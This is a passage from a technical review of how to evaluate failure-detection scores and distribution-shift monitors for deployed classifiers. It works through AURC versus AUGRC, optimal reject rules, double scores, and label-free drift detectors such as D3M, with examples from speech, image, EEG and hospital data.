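$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(s(X) \le \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = P\big(E = 1 \mid s(X) \le \tau\big)$$

A system that flags nothing has 100% coverage, and its selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is good, also reduces the risk.

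Suppose the digit recogniser processes five recordings and gets two wrong. The table lists all five from most to least trusted. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the system accepts that recording and all those above it.

| Mistrust score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 40% | 50% |
| 0.4 | right | 60% | 33% |
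| 0.5 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. The area under it, AURC, summarises all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. Gogulapati computes it as the average of the selective risks $R_k$ after accepting the $k$ most trusted inputs:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

The AURC for the five recordings is 29.7%. A score assigned at random would have an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, so its expected AURC would also be 40%. A perfect score would rank both mistakes last and have an AURC of 13%, which is above zero because accepting four or more of the five recordings means accepting at least one mistake.

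### The argument for a common test

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers in four fields (misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation) are working on the same problem without comparing their methods. They all say they want to prevent a classifier's silent failures, meaning wrong predictions that nobody flags. The paper identifies three pitfalls in how these researchers test their scores.

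Each field has its own metrics, some of which exclude rival methods or treat them unfairly. Misclassification detection uses AUROC to measure how well a score separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions. But some methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which errors it makes. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 inputs right, and its score has an AUROC of 80%. A new training method makes ten more predictions wrong, and all ten get the highest mistrust scores. If the original errors still outrank 80% of the remaining correct predictions, AUROC rises to 90%, although the classifier has become worse. AURC gets worse because it counts the extra errors.

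The tests also cover few causes of failure. Researchers mostly test misclassification detectors on held-out familiar data and OOD detectors on new classes. They seldom test either on covariate shift, even though benchmarks for classifier accuracy cover it in detail.

The last pitfall is claiming that a score catches a classifier's failures, then testing whether it can tell one dataset from another. Guérin and colleagues also criticised this mismatch with their out-of-model-scope definition.

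Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric because it works with any score and depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its errors. For tests on new classes, they remove the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Leaving these on the trusted side would reward a score for rating errors as trustworthy. Counting them as inputs to flag would also measure how well the score detects the classifier's errors, but the test is meant to measure only how well it detects new classes.

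The adjustment is sensible for that narrow purpose, but a deployed system can't remove its own mistakes from its inputs. Results from such a test therefore need a second figure showing how well the score detects mistakes on familiar data. Otherwise a score that is useless at detecting misclassified spoken digits would look excellent because it detects new words well.

### The FD-Shifts study

To put this into practice, Jaeger and colleagues ran a large comparison called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on six image datasets, which included wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and microscope slides of tissue as well as the familiar CIFAR collections. They then tested the scores on four kinds of input:

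- held-out familiar images
- images with the same corruptions as ImageNet-C
- unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as a new breed of a known animal, or images from a new source
- new classes, some similar to the trained ones and some from an entirely different kind of image

The scores came from all four fields and included MSP, predictive entropy, several scores based on test-time dropout, Max-Logit, Mahalanobis distance and three methods that train the network to estimate its own confidence. The networks were small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Most results are averages over five training runs.

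No published method beat plain softmax confidence (MSP) on both familiar data and every kind of shift. MSP, or its average over dropout passes, was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. The table gives AURC for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Max-Logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
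| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes (house numbers) | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on one set of new classes, so a developer who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have chosen it. But on unfamiliar varieties of known classes, its AURC was more than twice that of MSP.

The best method overall isn't the best on every dataset. On held-out tissue slides, one of the trained-confidence methods had an AURC of 0.4% with the convolutional network, compared with 1.0% for MSP. But on the wildlife photographs, the same method did much worse than MSP, with 10.1% against 6.2%.

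Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had been lowering MSP's measured performance. When a network is very confident, its top probability can be so close to 1 that it gets rounded to exactly 1, which leaves many inputs tied. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the test images for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting its mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%. Part of the published lead of some newer scores over MSP may therefore be due to rounding.

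### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

Two years later, a team that included Jaeger and Lüth argued that AURC was the wrong summary (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). They accept selective risk as a description of a system at one chosen threshold, but object to averaging it over all thresholds because each risk has a different denominator.

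In the five-recording example, a mistake in first place adds 100 percentage points to the selective risk at the lowest coverage, then 50, 33, 25 and 20 points as coverage increases. That contributes 45.7 points to AURC. A mistake in second place contributes 25.7 points, and one in last place 4. Suppose one score puts the two mistakes in first and last place, and another puts them in second and fourth. Each score ranks three of the six pairs of right and wrong predictions correctly, so both have an AUROC of 50%, but AURC is 49.7% for the first score and 34.7% for the second.

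Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of *all* inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong:

$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = P\big(E = 1,\ s(X) \le \tau\big)$$

The area under this curve is AUGRC. With the finite-sample weights given in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), mistakes in the five places contribute 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 percentage points. The contributions now fall by an equal 4 points from each place to the next, and both scores get an AUGRC of 20%.

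AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy $a$ and on the AUROC for separating its errors from its correct predictions:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is half the probability that the classifier is wrong on the more trusted of two randomly drawn inputs. For the original five recordings, $a$ is 0.6 and AUROC is 4/6, so the formula gives an AUGRC of 16%. Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

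Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores. Changing the metric changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a trained-confidence score rose from eighth place to third, while entropy with test-time dropout fell from fifth to seventh. The trained-confidence score came with a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better, but AURC had ranked it below entropy because it gave very high trust to a handful of the classifier's 446 mistakes. The researchers looked at these images and found them ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had penalised the score partly for flaws in the test data.

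AURC is an average that gives the top few inputs most of the weight. One could defend this because confident mistakes are worse, since a system makes them even with a strict threshold. But an operator who cares about strict thresholds can report the selective risk at those thresholds, which is easier to interpret. The main finding of FD-Shifts, that no score consistently outperformed MSP, also holds with AUGRC, although averaging over dropout passes improved MSP in most settings.

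### One number for the model and the score

AURC and AUGRC both combine the quality of the classifier with the quality of the score, which helps somebody choosing a complete system. In an earlier study, ConfidNet had beaten softmax with test-time dropout on AUROC, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet, so a user would get fewer silent failures with dropout despite its lower AUROC.

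It is a disadvantage for somebody who wants to know whether a score is good. On a large test set, the AURC of a perfect score depends only on the classifier's error rate $e$:

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} = e + (1 - e)\ln(1 - e)$$

With MSP, Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network for CIFAR-100 had an AURC of 7.7%, and their vision transformer had one of 1.4%. The networks' error rates were 26.7% and 8.4%, so perfect scores would have given AURCs of 3.9% and 0.4%. Even a perfect score would have left the convolutional network with a higher AURC than the transformer had with MSP. The AUROCs for detecting mistakes were only three points apart, at 87.3% and 90.3%.

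*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, corrects for this with a relative AURC. It is zero for a perfect score and one for a random ranking:

$$\text{relative AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The two networks then get about 0.17 and 0.13, which is a fairer comparison of their scores. But the correction doesn't remove the extra weight on confident errors, which is why Traub and colleagues reject a similar normalised version.

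AUGRC is easier to separate into its parts because its formula contains accuracy and AUROC explicitly. For the same reason, it adds nothing to AUROC when the classifier is fixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC and AUROC always rank two scores computed from the same predictions in the same order. AUGRC is therefore most useful for comparing methods that change the classifier, and reporting accuracy and AUROC beside it shows where any improvement came from.

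Researchers usually compute all of these summaries without accounting for how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same places in the ranking have the same AURC, even if one system's errors are far more harmful. To account for this difference, researchers must assign an explicit weight to each kind of error.

### The best rule for rejecting an input

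Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked what the ideal system would do if it knew the distributions of familiar and shifted inputs. In their cost model, a correct prediction on a familiar input costs nothing and a wrong one costs, for example, 1. Three more costs cover the remaining cases:

- $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting a familiar input
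- $\varepsilon_2$ for making a prediction on a shifted input
- $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting a shifted input, which has to be less than $\varepsilon_2$

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are shifted, and let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the densities of familiar and shifted inputs at $x$. The best rule depends on $r(x)$, the expected error of the prediction if the input is familiar, and on $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$, which measures how much more likely $x$ is among shifted inputs than among familiar ones.

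Accepting the prediction is better than rejecting it when the expected cost is lower:

$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3$$

Moving the $\varepsilon_3$ term to the left and dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ gives the theorem. The system should accept an input when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;<\; \varepsilon_1$$

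The factor $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)$ is the odds that the input is shifted. The ideal mistrust score is therefore the risk of an ordinary mistake plus the odds of a shift, weighted by how much harm a rejection would prevent.

Suppose that $\varepsilon_1 = 0.3$, $\varepsilon_2 = 1$, $\varepsilon_3 = 0$ and $\pi = 0.1$, so the multiplier on $g$ is $0.1/0.9$, or 1/9.

| Input | $r$ | $g$ | Sum | Decision |
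|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear digit | 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 | accept |
| A sound that resembles a digit but is more typical of other words | 0.05 | 5 | 0.61 | reject |
| A mumbled digit | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.41 | reject |

No threshold on $r$ alone can produce these three decisions, because the first two inputs have the same $r$. A threshold on $g$ alone can't either. The mumbled digit has the lowest $g$, so any threshold that accepts the clear digit accepts the mumbled one too.

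If there are no shifted inputs, the second term disappears and the rule accepts whenever $r(x) < \varepsilon_1$, which is Chow's early rejection rule. If the operator sets limits instead of costs, such as accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones, the sum is still the right form, and only the multiplier on $g$ and the threshold change. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form from a limit on the total number of rejections.

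The theorem assumes a penalty of $\varepsilon_2$ for every prediction on a shifted input, even a correct one. This assumption matters for covariate shift. If digits spoken through the hissing microphone count as shifted, the optimal rule may reject sound predictions.

### Two metrics with opposite rankings

Franc and colleagues built an artificial problem with known distributions to show what happens when a score contains only one of the two terms. Each input is a single number. Three familiar classes are centred on −1, 1 and 3, and they overlap enough that even the best classifier sometimes confuses them. The shifted inputs, a quarter of the total, cluster tightly around 3, the centre of the third class.

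The table compares four scores on two common metrics. AUROC measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from shifted ones, and OSCR summarises accuracy on accepted familiar inputs across different rates of accepting shifted ones. The last column gives the error rate on accepted familiar inputs when the system must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR | Error rate within the limits |
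|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| $r + 0.2g$ | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| $r$ only | 0.76 | 0.86 | can't meet the limits |
| $r + \mu g$, with $\mu$ tuned | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

AUROC ranks the first three scores in the order of the table, and OSCR reverses that ranking. For inputs near 3, the classifier gives the third class a probability of about 91%, so a score based on $r$ trusts the shifted inputs there. A score based on $g$ rejects that region but accepts inputs near 0, where the first two classes are equally likely and the classifier is right little more than half the time. The fixed mixture in the second row is the best of the three in practice, but neither metric ranks it first.

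The problem is deliberately hard because the shifted inputs lie where the classifier is confident. If they lay between the classes, $r$ alone would flag many of them. This may be why MSP does well on many real datasets even though it doesn't estimate $g$.

Narasimhan and colleagues show how badly MSP can do in other cases. Suppose two recordings are so unclear that all ten digits are equally likely for each. The first has a 5% chance of being a word that isn't a digit, and the second has a 95% chance. Softmax divides the probability only among the digits, so the top probability is 10% for both, and no threshold on MSP can accept the first and reject the second.

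### Double scores in practice

A good rule needs both terms, so Franc and colleagues propose double-score methods, which add a score for mistakes to a score for shifts. MSP is a natural choice for the mistake score, because one minus the top probability estimates $r(x)$. For the shift score, they tried ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the embedding is, and the distance to the nearest training embeddings.

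On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the shifted data, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 89.6% and an OSCR of 97.4%, while MSP had 87.1% and 97.7%. The combination matched the better figure on both, but the practical gain was small. When the system accepted 80% of familiar images, the error rate on them was 0.65% for the combination, 0.67% for nearest neighbours and 0.68% for MSP.

The comparison is also biased towards the combination, because the evaluation picks the best multiplier using the same labelled examples it reports results on. A multiplier of zero leaves only MSP, and a very large one leaves only the other score, so the combination can hardly look worse than either score alone. A developer who doesn't know what the shift will be has to guess the multiplier.

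Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can be sure of learning a near-optimal rule from familiar data alone, however much there is, because familiar data don't determine $g$. Their method therefore also uses an unlabelled recording of the deployed system's inputs, which mixes familiar and shifted ones. It trains a second classifier to tell that mixture from the training data and estimates $g$ from the result. The recording needs no labels, but the system can't learn to detect a shift until the shift has begun.

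*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li et al., 2026) tested double scores on a larger scale. Its systems accept an input only if the input's mistrust is below one threshold on a shift score and below another on MSP, whereas the theorem adds the two terms. With the costs used above, an input with $r = 0.25$ and $g = 1$ passes if each term only has to be below 0.3, but the optimal rule rejects it because the sum is 0.36.

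The evaluation counted mistakes on familiar images as errors, along with every accepted image from a new class. The table gives AURC for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, first on new classes similar to the training classes and then on more distant classes. For double scores, the table gives a version of AURC that uses the lowest risk any pair of thresholds can achieve at each coverage.

| Shift score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
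|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP only) | 24.1% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Energy | 35.6% | 21.4% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| ViM | 30.0% | 14.0% | 23.2% | 8.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.2% | 9.9% | 22.6% | 7.7% |

All three shift scores were worse than MSP when used alone. Adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP cut AURC by about a fifth on distant classes but by only 6% on similar ones. Adding the energy score made almost no difference, presumably because it and MSP are computed from the same logits.

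These double-score figures are optimistic because choosing the best thresholds at each coverage requires knowing which predictions are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also ran a test with thresholds fixed in advance, chosen using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, and then used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data in the test. The double score had an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for MSP and 24.9 for ReAct, the shift score they had combined with MSP. With thresholds chosen in hindsight on the test data, the three figures would have been 31.9, 27.2 and 30.3. The double score therefore lost 5.9 points from having its thresholds set on the wrong kind of shift, several times its 1.1-point gain over ReAct alone.

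The best shift score to add depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores by AURC and AUGRC, using networks trained on four image datasets. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they left misclassified familiar images out of the tests on shifted data and tested separately how well the scores found mistakes. Scores based on output probabilities were best at finding mistakes, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On shifted data, energy and Max-Logit led for convolutional networks when the shift was small, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings led when it was large. For transformers, most of the leading scores measure how poorly a few main directions in the training data reconstruct an embedding.

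They also tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network without any shifted data, using only measurements of how tightly its training embeddings cluster. The predictions worked well from one convolutional design to another. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the suggested scores did about as well as the same number of scores chosen at random.

These benchmarks create shifts by mixing datasets, but natural shifts can be harder. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 confidence scores on Android apps over 30 months, as both malware and legitimate software changed. They measured each score by its excess AURC, the difference between its AURC and that of a perfect ranking. The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable score, however many apps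 analysts could label each month. For most classifiers, withholding the least trusted predictions lowered F1 on the remaining apps. One detector flags apps far from the centres of the known classes, but its errors were concentrated among apps close to them.

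## Monitoring a stream of inputs

The operator of a deployed model may care less about any single recording than about whether the stream of inputs has changed, for instance because somebody has replaced the microphone. A monitor for such changes can fail by raising a false alarm, or by detecting a change late or not at all.

### False alarms and detection delay

The average time to a false alarm is the average number of inputs before a monitor's first alarm when no change happens. If the operator restarts the monitor after each alarm, the inverse of this number is the false-alarm rate over time. The detection delay is the number of inputs from the change to the alarm, counting the first changed input. A good monitor has a long average time to a false alarm and a short detection delay.

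Suppose the monitor flags 5% of recordings when nothing has changed and 80% after a change, and raises an alarm at every flag. It then takes an average of 1.25 recordings to detect a change. But when nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm every 20 recordings on average, or three an hour if one recording arrives each minute. Waiting for several flags before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

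Constant rules fail here too. A rule that always raises an alarm has a delay of one input, but it also gives a false alarm after one input. The delay is infinite for a rule that never raises an alarm, though it has no false alarms. If a rule raises an alarm at random with probability $q$ at each input, the average delay and the average time to a false alarm are both $1/q$, so an average of 1,000 inputs between false alarms means an average delay of 1,000 inputs.

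A timer that goes off every 1,000 inputs seems to do better, because its average delay is only about 500 inputs if the change comes at a random moment. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, remove this advantage by using the average delay for the worst possible moment of change. The timer's delay is then 1,000 inputs.

### A window of recent scores

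The second stage of TRUST-LAPSE, a method by Bhaskhar and colleagues, compares two sets of per-input mistrust scores. A reference window contains the scores of randomly chosen training examples. A sliding window contains the scores of consecutive inputs from the stream and moves one input at a time. Each window has 25 scores for images and 50 for speech and EEG.

The Mann–Whitney test compares the windows by their AUROC, $u$, which is the share of pairs, one score from each window, in which the stream score is higher. If both windows come from the same distribution, $u$ is close to 0.5. With 50 scores in each window, $u$ then falls below 0.39 or above 0.61 only about 5% of the time, and the test at the 0.05 level treats such a value as evidence of a change.

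Pooling makes a weak score more useful. The per-input score separated stray words from digits with an AUROC of 73.9%, so $u$ should average about 0.74 when the window contains only stray words, far above chance. But the window takes time to fill, and on average $u$ passes 0.61 when about 24 of the 50 recordings are stray words.

As printed, the sliding window formula starts at the current input and runs forward. A live system would therefore have to wait for later inputs before judging the current one, or use a window that covers earlier inputs instead.

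### The drift test

Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 inputs for each domain. They built the streams from equal blocks of 50 to 5,000 inputs. For each block they chose familiar or shifted data at random, with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, and drew all the block's inputs from that data. A stream's error is the share of inputs that the monitor wrongly flagged or trusted.

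The error was below 20% in more than 93% of EEG streams and below 10% in more than 73%. For speech, it was below 20% in more than 97% of streams and below 10% in more than 85%. For images, accuracy was close to 99% in over 95% of streams.

An error just under 20% is not impressive by itself. When the probability is 0.2, one side makes up about a fifth of the stream, so a rule that always assigns inputs to the other side has an expected error of 20%. By chance, this rule would fall below 20% in 38–64% of such streams, depending on the block length. TRUST-LAPSE fell below 20% clearly more often than this rule would have, even if every stream had been this lopsided. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the best constant rule has an expected error of 50% and 30%, respectively. The published results don't separate the streams by probability, so they don't show how well the monitor did at each one.

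An operator who used the 0.05 level would get regular false alarms. A stream of 10,000 familiar recordings contains 200 separate windows of 50, and about ten of them would fail the test by chance. For a seizure detector that processes one-minute clips, that is a false alarm about every 17 hours. Testing again after every clip would make false alarms more frequent.

In the drift test, Bhaskhar and colleagues used a different rule to flag inputs. They used k-means clustering to divide the Mann–Whitney scores into a group to trust and a group to flag. K-means finds two groups in any set of scores that aren't all identical, so it flags part of a stream even if nothing has changed. In streams of two 5,000-input blocks, both blocks came from the same side between 50% and 68% of the time. If the researchers clustered each stream separately, this rule probably increased their reported errors. It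 would do more harm in a hospital, where nothing changes on most days. Clustering a complete stream also requires scores that a live monitor doesn't have yet.

The errors also look smaller because the researchers didn't count a delay as an error if the monitor detected the change within one window. With blocks of 50 speech or EEG inputs, this allowance covers the whole block, so a monitor that takes 49 one-minute clips to react scores the same as one that reacts at once. In one example, TRUST-LAPSE detected a change in an EEG stream within 15 clips, but the results include no average delay.

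Real streams may also be harder than the ones tested. Bhaskhar and colleagues justify the window by noting that consecutive inputs are usually related, but they shuffled the test data before building their streams. In a clinic, 50 consecutive clips may all come from one patient. If that patient's brain activity is unusual but the model handles it well, the window could still differ sharply from a reference drawn from many patients. The researchers also do not report drift errors for the baseline scores with the same windows, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the TRUST-LAPSE score and how much from pooling.

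### Harmful and harmless shift

The EEG test counted clips from other hospitals as shifted whether or not the seizure detector was right about them. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that don't make the model much worse. Let $R_S$ be the model's error rate on familiar data and $R_T$ its error rate on the new data. A shift is harmful if

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the operator chooses. This is the stream version of data that the model "cannot generalise to", and it works much like the accuracy floor that Guérin and colleagues considered for sets of images.

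Their monitor needs correct labels for at least some of the new inputs, although these may arrive late. It computes an upper confidence bound on $R_S$ from held-out data and a lower confidence bound on $R_T$ that it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon$. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With the same margin and $\varepsilon$ set to five points, the monitor would raise an alarm for a recogniser with a measured error rate of 15% once the lower bound on its new error rate passed 22.5%.

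The bounds are valid at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, however long the monitor runs. Ordinary confidence bounds don't guarantee this. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary 10% bound after each new input, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of streams.

With this guarantee, a change that comes late can take long to detect. Suppose the recogniser's error rate is 15% for 10,000 recordings and then jumps to 35%. Its average error rate since the start doesn't reach 22.5% until 6,000 recordings later. Starting a new test at every input, and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, avoids this dilution. The guarantee is then that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method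 that, on average, detects larger rises in the error rate sooner.

How severe a shift looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a handwritten-digit classifier on images with motion blur, zigzag lines or a slight displacement. Only displacement, which looks the mildest, consistently triggered their alarm for harmful shift. By contrast, a test they ran for any change in the data gave similar results on two slow drifts, one harmless and one harmful.

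### Detecting harm without labels

Labels are often expensive or come too late. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) proposed Detectron, which doesn't need labels for the new inputs. It trains new classifiers to match the correct labels on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a batch of new inputs. If they can disagree much more on the new inputs than on unseen inputs from the training distribution, the training data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the deployed model may be wrong about them. Detectron trains new classifiers for every batch, so it needs continued access to the training data.

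D3M avoids both requirements. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, replace the newly trained classifiers with random samples from the deployed model:

1. **Train.** The model's last layer outputs a normal distribution over logits for each input instead of a single set of logits. The prediction $\bar{y}_i$ for input $i$ is the class with the highest softmax probability, averaged over this distribution.
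2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of $m$ held-out familiar inputs. For each input, sample logits and then a label $\hat{y}_i$ from the resulting probabilities, and record the share of the batch on which $\hat{y}_i$ differs from $\bar{y}_i$. Sample 5,000 times and keep the highest share, $\phi$. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** Compute $\phi$ in the same way for a batch of $m$ new inputs, without labels. Raise an alarm if it reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the 1,000 calibration values.

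In symbols, with $k$ numbering the samples,

$$\phi = \max_{k} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\big]$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, about 50 of the 1,000 calibration batches reach the threshold.

D3M is closely related to MSP. Before sampling a label, it divides the logits by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used on three of their four datasets, the probability that a sampled label differs from the prediction is one minus the top probability. The expected disagreement is therefore the batch's average MSP mistrust score, so D3M is likely to miss shifts that make the model confidently wrong. Nguyen and colleagues compared seven methods but didn't include the average MSP score, which would have been an informative baseline.

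### What D3M guarantees

Each new batch from the familiar distribution has a probability of about $\alpha$ of raising a false alarm. At $\alpha = 5\%$, an operator who checks one batch a day should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove results for an idealised version that searches all classifiers with a low enough error on familiar data. The proofs assume two classes and a correct label for each input that doesn't change. Under a harmless shift, the false-alarm probability is at most

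$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\big(e^{-n\varepsilon_0^2 + d}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\varepsilon_0$ is a safety margin on the classifiers' error and $d$ measures how flexible they are. The bound is useful only if $n\varepsilon_0^2$ exceeds $d$. With 50,000 examples and a margin of five percentage points, $n\varepsilon_0^2$ is 125, and $d$ is far larger for a modern neural network.

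In these proofs, a shift counts as harmful if some classifier that does well on familiar data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the familiar data. A shift can therefore count as harmful even when the deployed model makes no mistakes. This happens, for example, if the digit recogniser is perfect with both the old microphone and a new one, but another classifier that is perfect with the old microphone fails with the new one.

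The paper shows that disagreement implies a higher error rate if the disagreement rate rises by at least $2(\kappa + \varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. But disagreement is one of these events, so its rate can rise by at most $\kappa$, and no real shift can meet the condition. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a false alarm on every shift that the deployed model handles well, and the evidence that the method avoids such alarms comes from experiments.

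The idealised version will also miss some harmful shifts. If the alternative classifiers can disagree with the model at least as much on familiar data as on new data, the detection rate is only on the order of $\alpha$, even with unlimited inputs. This is less likely with a more accurate model, because the alternatives can disagree with it less on familiar data.

### Tests on benchmarks and hospital patients

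Nguyen and colleagues used three benchmarks on which models are known to perform worse: heart-disease records from other hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10) and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives detection rates for batches of 50 inputs. The two-sample classifier is a separate model trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Method | False-alarm level | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
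|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 10% | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Two-sample classifier | 5% | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as competitive with the best methods, but their comparison favours it. Their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% false-alarm level, but D3M was allowed 10%. They also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are and was the strongest at this batch size. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on all three benchmarks.

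D3M's results also depend on favourable settings. Nguyen and colleagues chose these settings partly by how well D3M detected the shift being tested, which an operator can't do for an unexpected change. They counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could make the same check, since it needs no shifted inputs. Even among these runs, the detection rate for the shift in the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

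All three benchmarks contain harmful shifts, so they can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, the researchers used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in the GEMINI dataset. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on earlier admissions and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that methods based on distances between distributions raised many alarms in the same periods, which suggests that the patient data had changed in ways that did little harm.

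Another experiment created a harmful shift by training on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding patients over 85 to the test batches. D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients grew. The results are encouraging both for flagging harmful shift and for leaving sound predictions trusted, but they come from one prediction task.

For the hospital data, the researchers used batches of 200 patients and a 5% significance level. The first half of 2018 had 18,233 patients, enough for 91 batches, so a hospital monitoring them all should still expect four or five false alarms in six months. Whether staff would tolerate that depends on how long each alarm takes to investigate.

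### Faults during a simulated landing

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, influences the inputs it receives next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) tests monitors for such agents on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It fits eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduces nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Each fault starts at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it.

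The benchmark includes a null baseline, which identifies detectors that merely respond to the passage of time. It scores normal episodes as if a fault had started at step 166, so an AUROC above 50% means that the score rises during an ordinary landing. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 81.2% with no fault present. Its AUROC was 90.1% with real faults, but 53.9% when the researchers compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of a normal episode.

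The table uses this same-step comparison for AUROC and the false-flag rate, and averages each figure over the nine faults. If a detector never raised an alarm, the benchmark recorded a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-flag rate at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
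| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| Separation of similar trajectories | 53.9% | 74.2% | 262 |
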